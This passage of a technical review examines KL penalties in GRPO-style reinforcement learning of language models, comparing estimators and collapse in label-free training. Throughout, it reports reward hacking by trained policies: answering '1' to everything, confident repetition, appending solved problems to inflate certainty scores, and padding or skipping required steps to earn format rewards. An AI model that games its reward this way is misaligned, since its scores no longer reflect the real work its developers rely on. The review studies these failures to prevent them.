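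Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Other forms of optimisation don't necessarily avoid it. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result, under somewhat stronger conditions, for a procedure that keeps only responses above a reward threshold.

They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scores unusually highly. Using the best sequence they found for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. Even so, they argue that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training with imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

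A majority-vote reward is safe from this failure because no response can earn more than 1. Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as one way to prevent it. Self-certainty has no upper limit in principle, so it lacks this protection.

The theory's more encouraging result doesn't carry over to votes. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound. But correctness has an upper limit, and voting errors depend on whether a response is correct. When the majority is wrong, every correct rollout has an error of −1 and every majority rollout has an error of +1, so the responses that training should encourage get no reward.

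### Whether another anchor or measure would help

A KL penalty discourages exploits that are unlikely under the reference model, but these may not be the ones a trusted person would avoid. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem in reference models trained to imitate people. Such a model is uncertain about what people would do in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Penalising divergence from it amounts to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do".

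The paper proposes a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives an action substantial probability only when the evidence leaves little doubt that the trusted person might take it. The rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". If the imitator is cautious enough, the KL penalty toward it is at least as strong as a penalty toward the person's own behaviour. But the imitator may be so cautious that every policy has a large or even infinite KL divergence from it. The system would then have to ask a person for help, and might have to keep asking.

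In label-free training, a more cautious reference model would mainly increase the penalty on strange outputs. A person wouldn't calculate 68.4 g and write 0, so a pessimistic imitator of people should give that response almost no probability. It would do less to discourage ordinary mistakes, because people make them too. If people often count 1 as a prime, even a perfect imitator of people would often answer 78 to the prime-number problem, so the KL penalty on that answer would be small.

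Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) show that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and propose penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state instead. In a language model, the actions are tokens and the state is the text so far. Changing one answer token barely alters the policy's average action, but it may make the finished answers completely different. Kwa and colleagues, who cite this work, reply that their heavy-tail result also applies to the state-based penalty, so using it doesn't remove the weakness of KL divergence itself.

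Replacing KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which squares the ratio between the two probabilities instead of taking its logarithm, would change the penalties. Moving all the probability to an answer with reference probability p would give a penalty of 1/p − 1, which is 1.5 for the leading answer at 0.4 and 999 for a universal answer at 0.001. The universal answer's penalty would be 666 times as large, compared with 7.5 times under KL, so a developer would have a much wider range of coefficients that discourage it and still permit sharpening. But a wrong answer with a reference probability of 0.4 would still get the same penalty as a correct answer with that probability.

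## How GRPO computes the penalty, and what that changes

According to the formula, the penalty for near-random text in the DAPO run should have outweighed any agreement reward, but the run ended in such text anyway. This may be partly because of how the software turns its estimate of the divergence into a gradient. GRPO's usual method produces the gradient of a different penalty.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

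With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^5,000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so software can't compute the divergence exactly. It can estimate it one token at a time, because the divergence over whole responses is a sum over positions, averaged over the policy's rollouts. For each sampled token, it needs only the ratio

u = π_ref(token) / π_θ(token)

In a 2020 blog post, the researcher John Schulman described three estimators that use this ratio:

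k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

| Policy's probability | Reference's probability | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.907 | 23.85 | 5.908 |

The first two rows are the two answers from the earlier example, where the divergence was 0.226. The policy samples the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%. With those weights, k2 averages 0.170, but k1 and k3 both average 0.226, so they are *unbiased*, or right on average. Adding u − 1 to k1 doesn't change its average, because u averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples.

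Unlike k1, the estimator k3 can't be negative for a single token. It also usually varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.46 in this example compared with 0.54 for k1. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these two properties as the reasons for using k3 in GRPO.

The advantage shrinks when the two models are far apart. In the third row, the policy gives the universal answer 99.9% of the time, and the true divergence is 6.89. For nearly every sample, k3 is 5.91. The other 0.98 of the divergence comes from the one sample in a thousand with a different answer, for which k3 is 991. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that k3 can have severe bias or infinite variance in such cases.

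### In the reward or in the loss

PPO implementations usually subtract k1 from the reward. According to *SeRL* (2025), RLOO and Reinforce++, two relatives of GRPO, do the same. GRPO instead adds k3 to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, and the software differentiates it.

The two placements give different gradients. The average of an estimator k depends on the policy's parameters in two ways, through the probability of sampling each output y and through the value of k for that output. By the product rule,

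∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

Putting k in the reward omits the second term, because the software treats the reward as a constant. Putting k in the loss omits the first term, because the software doesn't account for how the parameters affect sampling. Either placement is correct only if the omitted term is zero.

For k1, the second term is Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, but adding k1 to the loss only adds noise to the gradient and applies no penalty.

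For k3 in the loss, the gradient for one sampled token is

∇k3 = ∇u − ∇ln u = (1 − u) ∇ln π_θ

Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, the 1 contributes nothing, and multiplying π_θ by u gives π_ref:

Σ π_θ (1 − u) ∇ln π_θ = −Σ π_ref ∇ln π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from reference to policy. The updates therefore reduce that divergence, although the logged value still estimates the intended one.

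The next table gives the factor that multiplies ∇ln π for each choice. A positive factor makes the sampled token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

| Estimator and placement | Factor | 0.9 vs 0.6 | 0.1 vs 0.4 | 0.999 vs 0.001 | Penalty in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | −ln u | 0.41 | −1.39 | 6.91 | KL(policy ‖ reference) |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
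| k3 in loss | 1 − u | 0.33 | −3 | 0.999 | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
| k3 in reward | u − 1 − ln u | 0.07 | 1.61 | 5.91 | The first KL minus the second |

k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it has the correct gradient when used as a loss. The worst choice, shown in the last row, is to put k3 in the reward. The answer whose probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 then gets a much larger penalty than the one whose probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, so the update moves the policy even further from the reference.

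Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive these results for k1, k2 and k3 in the loss and call GRPO's version a bug. They point out that its effect as a penalty is accidental. Multiplying the u − 1 in k3 by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but scales the penalty by that constant.

### What happens to abandoned answers

The reversed divergence grows without limit as the policy drops an answer that the reference model allowed. It should therefore protect such answers better than the intended penalty does. Tang and Munos give the best policy under it as

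π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, the leading answer was wrong and had a reference probability of 0.4, while the correct answer had 0.3. With a β of 0.04, the correct answer now keeps a share of 1.2%, compared with about one part in a hundred billion under the intended penalty. GRPO's normalisation reduces this to about 0.5% in groups of eight. That is too little to win a vote, but enough for the correct answer to appear now and then.

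These figures describe the average update, but in practice the protection depends on rare samples. Suppose the leading answer has reached 99.9%, so all other answers share 0.1%, down from 60% in the reference model. When one of them is sampled, u is about 600 and the factor is −599, which pushes very strongly to restore that answer. But 99.2% of groups of eight contain no such answer, and the penalty does almost nothing in those groups. Capping the size of each gradient would also weaken the rare corrections.

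Liu and colleagues describe the same imbalance. The factor in the k3 loss can't exceed 1 when the policy makes a token more likely than the reference does, even though the correct factor keeps growing. It becomes very large in magnitude when the policy makes a token much less likely.

### Experiments on the choice of estimator

The choice between the k3 loss and the correct gradient seems to matter little while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with true labels and a β of 0.001, and the two methods reached similar rewards at the same divergence. They attribute this to the two directions of KL being nearly equal at small distances.

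They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress. This test had no reward to maximise, but it resembles the case of a collapsing policy, which also ends up far from its reference model.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 problems with GRPO, sampling eight responses per problem. They set β to 0.5, 500 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. Training with k1 in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, and its rewards and response lengths varied less. This result fits the sampling problem, because a penalty that relies on rare samples will often be weaker than its average.

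Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with RLOO, true labels and four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

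Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better results. With Qwen and a β of 0.05, its scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. But the two penalties differ in strength at the same β, and both methods did worse as β rose, so some of k3's disadvantage could come from a penalty that was too strong.

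Shah and colleagues partly address this in a further experiment, which uses k3 in both the reward and the loss, with a β of 0.1, to restore the complete gradient. This combination beat k3 in the loss alone, and it beat k1 in the reward on the science tests. Both k3 setups use the same estimator, so the difference between them must come from the gradient's direction or strength.

The exponential growth of k3 causes more trouble when the formula is applied to a whole response at once. If the reference gives a response a log-probability 20 higher than the policy does, u is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that don't write one token after another and so need a whole-response estimate. It rejects k3 because of this exponential growth and reports stable training on Sudoku puzzles with k2.

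### The missing effect on later tokens

Each token also changes the text that comes after it, and so affects the later penalties. A penalty in the loss ignores this, because it adjusts each token only for its own ratio. Yao and colleagues derive the factor that token t should have for the intended penalty:

Aᵢ − β Σₛ ln[π_θ(token s) / π_ref(token s)], summed over s from t to the end of the response

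If the last three tokens of a response have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 6.9, the sums from each token to the end of the response are 7.2, 7.1 and 6.9. A correct loss that treats each token separately would use only 0.1, 0.2 and 6.9, so the first two tokens would get almost no penalty for leading to the third.

The difference is greatest when the policy drifts at every token. In the earlier estimate for near-random text, a 500-token response added 2 nats of divergence per token, or 1,000 in total. With a β of 0.001, the full gradient gives the first token a penalty of 1, about the size of a typical advantage. With k3 in the loss, a token that is more likely under the policy than under the reference gets a penalty of at most 0.001. If the DAPO run computed its penalty this way, the penalty was unlikely to stop the drift into gibberish, even though gibberish scored poorly under the objective.

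The later-token term is less clearly helpful when a policy changes only its final answer. If the policy calculates 68.4 g and then answers 0, the full gradient discourages the reasoning as well as the answer. The policy could reduce the penalty by answering 68.4, but it could also change its reasoning to lead to 0. An agreement reward that favours 0 would push it toward changing the reasoning.

Putting k1 in the reward includes the later tokens automatically, but it conflicts with GRPO's normalisation. Suppose all eight rollouts agree and earn 1, four have a total log-ratio of 10 and four have 12, and β is 0.001. After the penalty, the rewards are 0.990 and 0.988. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of 0.001, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. A β of 0.04 would give the same advantages, because β cancels out in a unanimous group. Tiny differences in the penalty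 therefore produce advantages as large as those from a full difference in reward.

Yao and colleagues report that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three models they trained. Shah and colleagues had good results with the penalty in the reward, probably because they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

As an alternative, Yao and colleagues propose Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), which computes the advantages from the reward alone and then subtracts the sum over later tokens. FRPO needs no extra passes through either model. They trained three Qwen3 base models with true labels on about 12,000 problems from DAPO. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

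| Model | AIME 2024, k3 in loss | AIME 2024, FRPO | AIME 2025, k3 in loss | AIME 2025, FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2 | 27.0 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 41.1 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 51.3 | 63.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO helped the largest model a great deal and hurt the middle one. With k3 in the loss, the 4-billion-parameter model scored more than twice as high on AIME 2025 as the 30-billion-parameter one. Scores may therefore vary widely between runs. The theoretical case for the missing term is much stronger than this evidence that adding it improves accuracy.

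### The DeepSeek-V3.2 correction

The averages so far assume that the current policy produced the samples. In practice, an older version, π_old, often did. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the ratio from GRPO's clipping term, ρ = π_θ / π_old. The software differentiates the ratio as well, which restores the missing part of the gradient:

∇(ρ k3) = ρ (k3 + 1 − u) ∇ln π_θ = −ρ ln u ∇ln π_θ

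The u terms cancel and leave the correct factor for each token. This works even on fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, because the derivative of ρ isn't zero there. For an answer that has fallen from 0.6 to 0.001, the factor changes from −599 to −6.4. DeepSeek says it made the change because the uncorrected k3 gives unbounded weights to tokens whose probability has fallen this way, and the resulting noisy updates accumulate and destabilise training.

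*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weighting each form of the penalty needs when samples come from an older policy. Shah and colleagues credit the paper with the same token-level correction, but note that it doesn't give the gradient for whole responses because it leaves out the effect on later tokens.

The drawback of the correction is that it weakens the penalty's pull on a policy close to collapse. When the leading answer's probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.999, the uncorrected k3 loss pushes back on its log-odds about 80 times as hard on average as the corrected loss does, though mostly through rare samples. The corrected penalty is smoother and matches the intended objective, but that objective does little to preserve answers whose probability under the policy is already close to zero.

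A KL penalty can stabilize training on old samples even when its gradient is biased. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles, using rollouts from policies that were several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with a β of 0.005 and either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

### The cost of a reference model

All of these penalties need the reference model's probability for every sampled token, so the software has to store a second model and run it over each rollout. A reference model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 14 GB. Training the policy typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, because it also needs gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The reference model adds about an eighth to the memory needed for training.

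By the usual rule of thumb, each token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. Scoring it with the reference model takes another 2, which adds about a quarter to the total. Training time usually grows by less than that, because the reference model can score a whole response at once, while the policy has to generate it token by token. If training changes only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, the software can switch the adapter off to recover the reference model without storing a second copy.

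### Moving the reference model

Some recipes update the reference model during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* did every 400 steps. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) also resets the optimiser's running averages each time it updates the reference model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), these updates are meant to keep the accumulated divergence from dominating the objective, which would otherwise stall training after a few hundred steps.

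NVIDIA describes such resets in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, with checkable rewards and a β of 0.0001. It reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and scores fell. They rose again after a reset, with the other settings unchanged.

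It is unclear how much of this recovery came from the new reference model, because the optimiser was reset at the same time. The penalty also seems too weak to have held training back. With k3 in the loss and a β of 0.0001, a token that is more likely under the policy than under the reference gets a penalty of at most 0.0001. The penalty could have been comparable to the reward only if some tokens had become thousands of times less likely than under the reference.

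After each reset, the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. Suppose the original reference model gave a universal answer with probability 0.001, and the policy gives it half the time at the reset. A policy that has fully collapsed to that answer is then only 0.69 nats from the new reference, compared with 6.9 from the original. The reset also increases the penalty for recovering. If the correct answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.01, a policy that always gives it is 4.6 nats from the new reference, compared with 1.2 from the original.

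With ground-truth labels, resetting the reference model to the current policy is fairly safe because correct answers still earn the reward. An agreement reward changes with the policy, so after a reset nothing in the objective ties the policy to the original model. NVIDIA timed its resets by validation scores, which require known answers. A label-free run could reset on a fixed schedule, but it might then adopt a collapsed policy as its new reference. The logged divergence would drop to zero at that moment, and developers would lose one of the few warning signs that don't need labels unless they also kept measuring the distance from the original model.

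## What happens when the penalty is added to label-free training

The calculations above indicate that the penalty, at the coefficients developers usually choose, is too weak to outweigh the gain from any exploit of the agreement reward. Two groups tested this directly by training the same model with and without the penalty. Three more groups kept a penalty on while studying something else, and their runs show whether a policy can collapse despite it.

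### One coefficient, five rewards

He et al. ran their label-free experiments without a KL penalty by default. They also tested a penalty with a β of 0.005 in the majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, keeping the other settings the same. The model improved slightly more at first, but training was noisier and collapsed only about 40 steps later than without the penalty. They concluded that these gains weren't worth the extra memory and instability.

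Other settings in the same series of tests had much larger effects. For example, splitting each batch into 64 updates made the collapse happen within 20 steps. The 40-step delay is hard to interpret because He and colleagues describe the default run, with eight rollouts and no penalty, as stable for the whole pass of about 270 steps. The delay may be in the start of the decline rather than in complete collapse.

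They had expected a bigger effect, because in their theory a larger β slows the policy's convergence on the majority answer. But in that theory, a β as small as 0.005 barely slows it, so they should have expected a short delay.

He and colleagues attribute the added noise to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. GRPO's usual k3 estimator may also have contributed, if their software used it. In the earlier example of a policy that gives its leading answer 99.9% of the time, k3 pushes the policy back toward the reference model with a factor of about 600 when one of the other answers appears. Multiplied by 0.005, this gives 3, which outweighs the advantage of −2.65 that an answer gets when it is the only one in a group of eight to differ from the rest. Such rare, large corrections would make training noisier without restraining the policy for long.

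The same coefficient did little for the four certainty rewards:

- With the two entropy rewards, the highest-scoring response to each problem was correct slightly more often, but the model still collapsed.
- With the probability of the whole response as the reward, the penalty made almost no difference and the model collapsed.
- With self-certainty, the model didn't collapse.

The penalty does not explain the last result, because in the same appendix self-certainty also stayed stable without one, at every number of rollouts and every update size that He and colleagues tried. It barely improved the model in those runs either.

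### Four coefficients with self-certainty

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of coefficients. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. It keeps the KL penalty, which EMPO drops. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH for 58 steps, about one pass through the data, with seven rollouts per problem.

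The table gives accuracy (%) on five benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, LiveCodeBench of programming tasks, and MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts a program's output. The last column gives the percentage of responses to general requests that a judge model rated above a baseline's, adjusted for response length.

| β | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
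|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 80.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.0001 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.005 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 6.5 |

The KL coefficient made little difference in mathematics. Scores varied by 1.7 points on GSM8K, where the run without a penalty did best, and by 2 points (ten problems) on MATH-500, where the largest coefficient did best.

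The penalty mattered more on tasks unlike the training data. With a β of 0.005, the model scored nearly twice as high on LiveCodeBench as without a penalty, and it did best on the three remaining benchmarks. Without a penalty, it scored below the untrained model on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the five accuracy columns, the scores are 44.7% with no penalty, 44.3% with a β of 0.0001, 47.0% with 0.005 and 46.3% with 0.01. Zhao and colleagues conclude that moderate values give the best accuracy, and call the penalty a critical safeguard against degeneration.

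Most of that advantage comes from LiveCodeBench, and much of it may come from the model learning to stop copying a placeholder comment. The prompt for these tasks includes this comment where the program should go. In an example that Zhao and colleagues print, the model copied the comment until step 20, wrote a wrong program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40. If another run makes this switch a little later, its score after 58 steps could be much lower for reasons unrelated to β. The penalty also isn't enough to produce the gain by itself. Under the same default settings, a run with true labels scored 8.5% on LiveCodeBench and one with majority voting scored 8.6%.

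The best coefficient is also in some doubt. The row for 0.005 repeats the paper's main result, which used the default penalty. The text gives this default as 0.005, but the list of training settings gives it as 0.0005. If the list is right, the best run used a tenth of the coefficient shown in its row.

### How far the two studies conflict

He and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect on accuracy, while Zhao and colleagues found that it helped. The two results mostly agree when compared on the same kind of task. He and colleagues tracked accuracy on competition mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues also found only a minor effect in mathematics. The benefit they reported was on code and general knowledge.

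The Intuitor experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents collapse, because none of its four runs collapsed, including the one without a penalty. The runs may have been too short. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH with a majority vote, the model collapsed only after more than two passes through the data. The majority-vote run by Zhao and colleagues also stopped after one pass, and at that point it scored 63.6% on MATH-500, the same as the run with true labels.

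Their other experiments suggest that the choice of reward and learning rate did more than the penalty to keep training stable. When they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an entropy reward, the model began to output the same character for every prompt after only a few updates. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes with each reward under identical settings. Accuracy peaked at similar levels in both runs, then declined steadily with the entropy reward but held up with self-certainty.

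Self-certainty also failed when the learning rate was too high. On Qwen2.5-7B, performance rose briefly and then deteriorated at 3 × 10⁻⁶, while training stayed stable at 1 × 10⁻⁶. He and colleagues used the lower rate throughout, which may partly explain why self-certainty never collapsed in their tests.

### Runs that collapsed with a penalty in place

Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on MATH and DAPO despite a KL penalty, for which they used a β of 0.001 by default. They trained with RLOO, so GRPO's normalisation can't have weakened the penalty.

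A model can also fail much sooner with the same coefficient. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 14,000 DAPO problems, using a majority vote among 16 rollouts. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved at first, then collapsed after about 50 steps.

Yu and colleagues' own method gives some credit to less common answers, penalises groups with very little agreement, and gives less weight to problems on which the original model was inconsistent. With this method, the model trained for about 1,600 steps without collapsing, again with a β of 0.001. When they recalculated the problem weights from the current policy instead of the original model, the model collapsed after about 100 steps. When they removed the weights, accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,500 steps. The penalty was the same in all these runs, so the reward design must have had far more influence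 than the penalty on when the model collapsed.

Ye and colleagues list a β of 0.005 among their general training settings. They don't say whether it applied to their majority-vote baseline, but their timings suggest that it did. Running the reference model took 3.0 of the baseline's 37.7 seconds per step, and the main reason to run it in GRPO is to compute the penalty.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this baseline's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a maximum of 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable answer. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By then the model was answering 1 almost every time, and 1 is the correct answer to 2.4% of the problems. At a β of 0.005, the KL penalty would have cancelled the 0.64 gain in reward only if the divergence had reached about 128 nats per response, far more than the 7 to 14 estimated earlier for changing only the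 final answer.

Ye and colleagues also found that, under majority voting, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens, so the overall divergence stayed low as accuracy approached zero. When they blocked the gradient on the answer tokens, training stayed stable at the same β.

Ye and colleagues' self-certainty baseline collapsed in a different way. During a run of ten passes, about 580 steps, the model fell into confident repetition and the KL divergence spiked. A KL penalty of 0.005 didn't prevent this, although penalizing divergence should counter this kind of failure. The result also casts doubt on the exception that He and colleagues found for self-certainty, since they trained for only about 270 steps. The two rewards may not be identical, though, because Ye and colleagues describe theirs as favouring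 responses with a high likelihood under the policy.

A larger model degraded less. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes with a majority vote, it didn't collapse to a single answer. Its validation accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%.

### Coefficients and outcomes

The table brings these runs together. Step counts are approximate, and the Intuitor runs appear with the default β given in the paper's text.

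| Study | Reward | Model | Problems | β | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 919 | 0.001 | 570 | Stable |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 | 0.001 | Over 1,500 | Collapsed after more than two passes |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | 0.001 | 1,200 | Declined from step 400–600, then collapsed |
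| Yu and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 14,000 | 0.001 | Over 50 | Collapsed after about 50 steps |
| He and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,398 | 0.005 | 270 | Collapsed about 40 steps later than without a penalty |
| Ye and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 7,500 | 0.005 | Up to 580 | Collapsed to the answer 1 |
| Ye and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7,500 | 0.005 | 580 | Improved, then fell below its starting accuracy |
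| Zhao and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 0.005 | 58 | Stable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 0 to 0.01 | 58 | Stable at all four values |
| He and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,398 | 0.005 | 270 | Stable |
| He and colleagues | Entropy (two versions), probability | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17,398 | 0.005 | 270 | Collapsed |

Only two majority-vote runs stayed stable, and each either used fewer than 1,000 problems or stopped after 58 steps. KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 don't prevent collapse in longer training on larger datasets.

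It is less certain whether the penalty delays reward hacking. Most of these runs have no matching run without a penalty, and comparing studies doesn't help because their models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of rollouts differ. The only measured delay is the 40 steps that He and colleagues report, and a difference that small between two runs could be partly chance.

### Whether the penalty suits fixed rewards better

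He and colleagues argue that the penalty has a weak effect because this kind of regularisation suits fixed rewards and can't stabilise training when the reward changes along with the policy.

Some results fit this explanation. Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they took the votes once from the original model instead of voting again at each step. The problem weights in *RESTRAIN* likewise worked when they came from the original model and failed when they followed the current policy.

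But a small penalty doesn't make every fixed reward safe. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the frozen base model to compute the self-certainty reward. At around step 100, the policy learned to raise its score by adding a second, already-solved problem to the end of its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current policy computed the reward, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

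Ye and colleagues tried another kind of reward that doesn't change with the policy, using three separately trained models that grade the reasoning in a response. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps, and in one, validation accuracy fell from 52.8% to zero.

A better explanation is that these fixed rewards leave different exploits open. A stored vote rewards one particular answer to each problem, so a policy that answers 1 to everything earns the reward only where the stored answer is 1. Frozen certainty scores and reasoning grades don't require a particular answer, and a policy can raise them with text that has little to do with the question. These comparisons all varied the reward and not the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed to the stable runs.

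### Stronger penalties

The largest KL coefficient β in the table is 0.01, and the largest in the majority-vote runs is 0.005. By the earlier estimate, a universal answer stops being advantageous under GRPO only when β exceeds about 0.26, or roughly 52 times the largest value in those runs. Their collapses are therefore not evidence that a much stronger penalty would fail.

The corresponding limit for sharpening is about 1.9 if the leading answer has a reference probability of 0.4. A β between 0.26 and 1.9 might therefore discourage the universal answer while still allowing sharpening.

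These figures depend on the assumed probabilities, and training may not reach the best policy. To test a penalty in this range, a developer would need to train past the point where an unpenalised run collapses, and repeat the penalised and unpenalised runs with several random seeds. Measuring accuracy on other subjects would also be useful, because the penalty made the most difference there in the Intuitor experiment.

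A penalty this strong would probably also limit how much the model improves. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose from 0.05 to 1 even when they trained with true labels.

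## Whether GRPO needs the penalty when answers can be checked

When a trusted answer sets the reward, a policy can't raise its score by being consistently wrong, which is the main danger of agreement rewards. Several influential labelled recipes from 2025 train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Some label-free methods, including EMPO, also omit it. Whether label-free methods should do so depends on why the labelled recipes dropped the penalty and what happened as a result.

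### A reward that stays accurate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the clearest argument for dropping the penalty. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is as accurate on a strange response as on a familiar one. They conclude that training with checked answers doesn't need the penalty, and that dropping it saves the memory and computation the reference model would use.

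"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs, with β, the weight on the KL penalty, set to zero throughout. A good result is therefore possible without the penalty. But the paper has no matching run with the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether adding it would have helped or hurt.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, apply the same argument to training for shorter responses, since a program can measure length as exactly as it can check an answer. They dropped the penalty and GRPO's normalisation, and rewarded only correct responses below a length limit. This reduces the method to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own short, correct responses. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186,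 while accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping the penalty from that of the other changes.

The argument covers only what the program checks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, and rewarded both accuracy and format. In one version of the format, the model was supposed to write down its observations before answering, but some responses skipped them and still earned the format reward. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with extra tags. Only the accuracy reward used ground-truth labels, and the format and length rewards were proxies.

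### Drift that training may need

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and academic partners, introduced the 17,000-problem dataset used in many of the label-free experiments. It drops the penalty for a different reason. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original. A model that learns to reason at length moves far from the original anyway, so the paper calls the restriction unnecessary.

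Policies drift, but not all of that drift is necessarily useful. A stronger argument against the penalty is that it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. If a base model usually answers in a few lines, it gives a low probability to pages of working and self-correction, so the policy is penalized for learning to write them.

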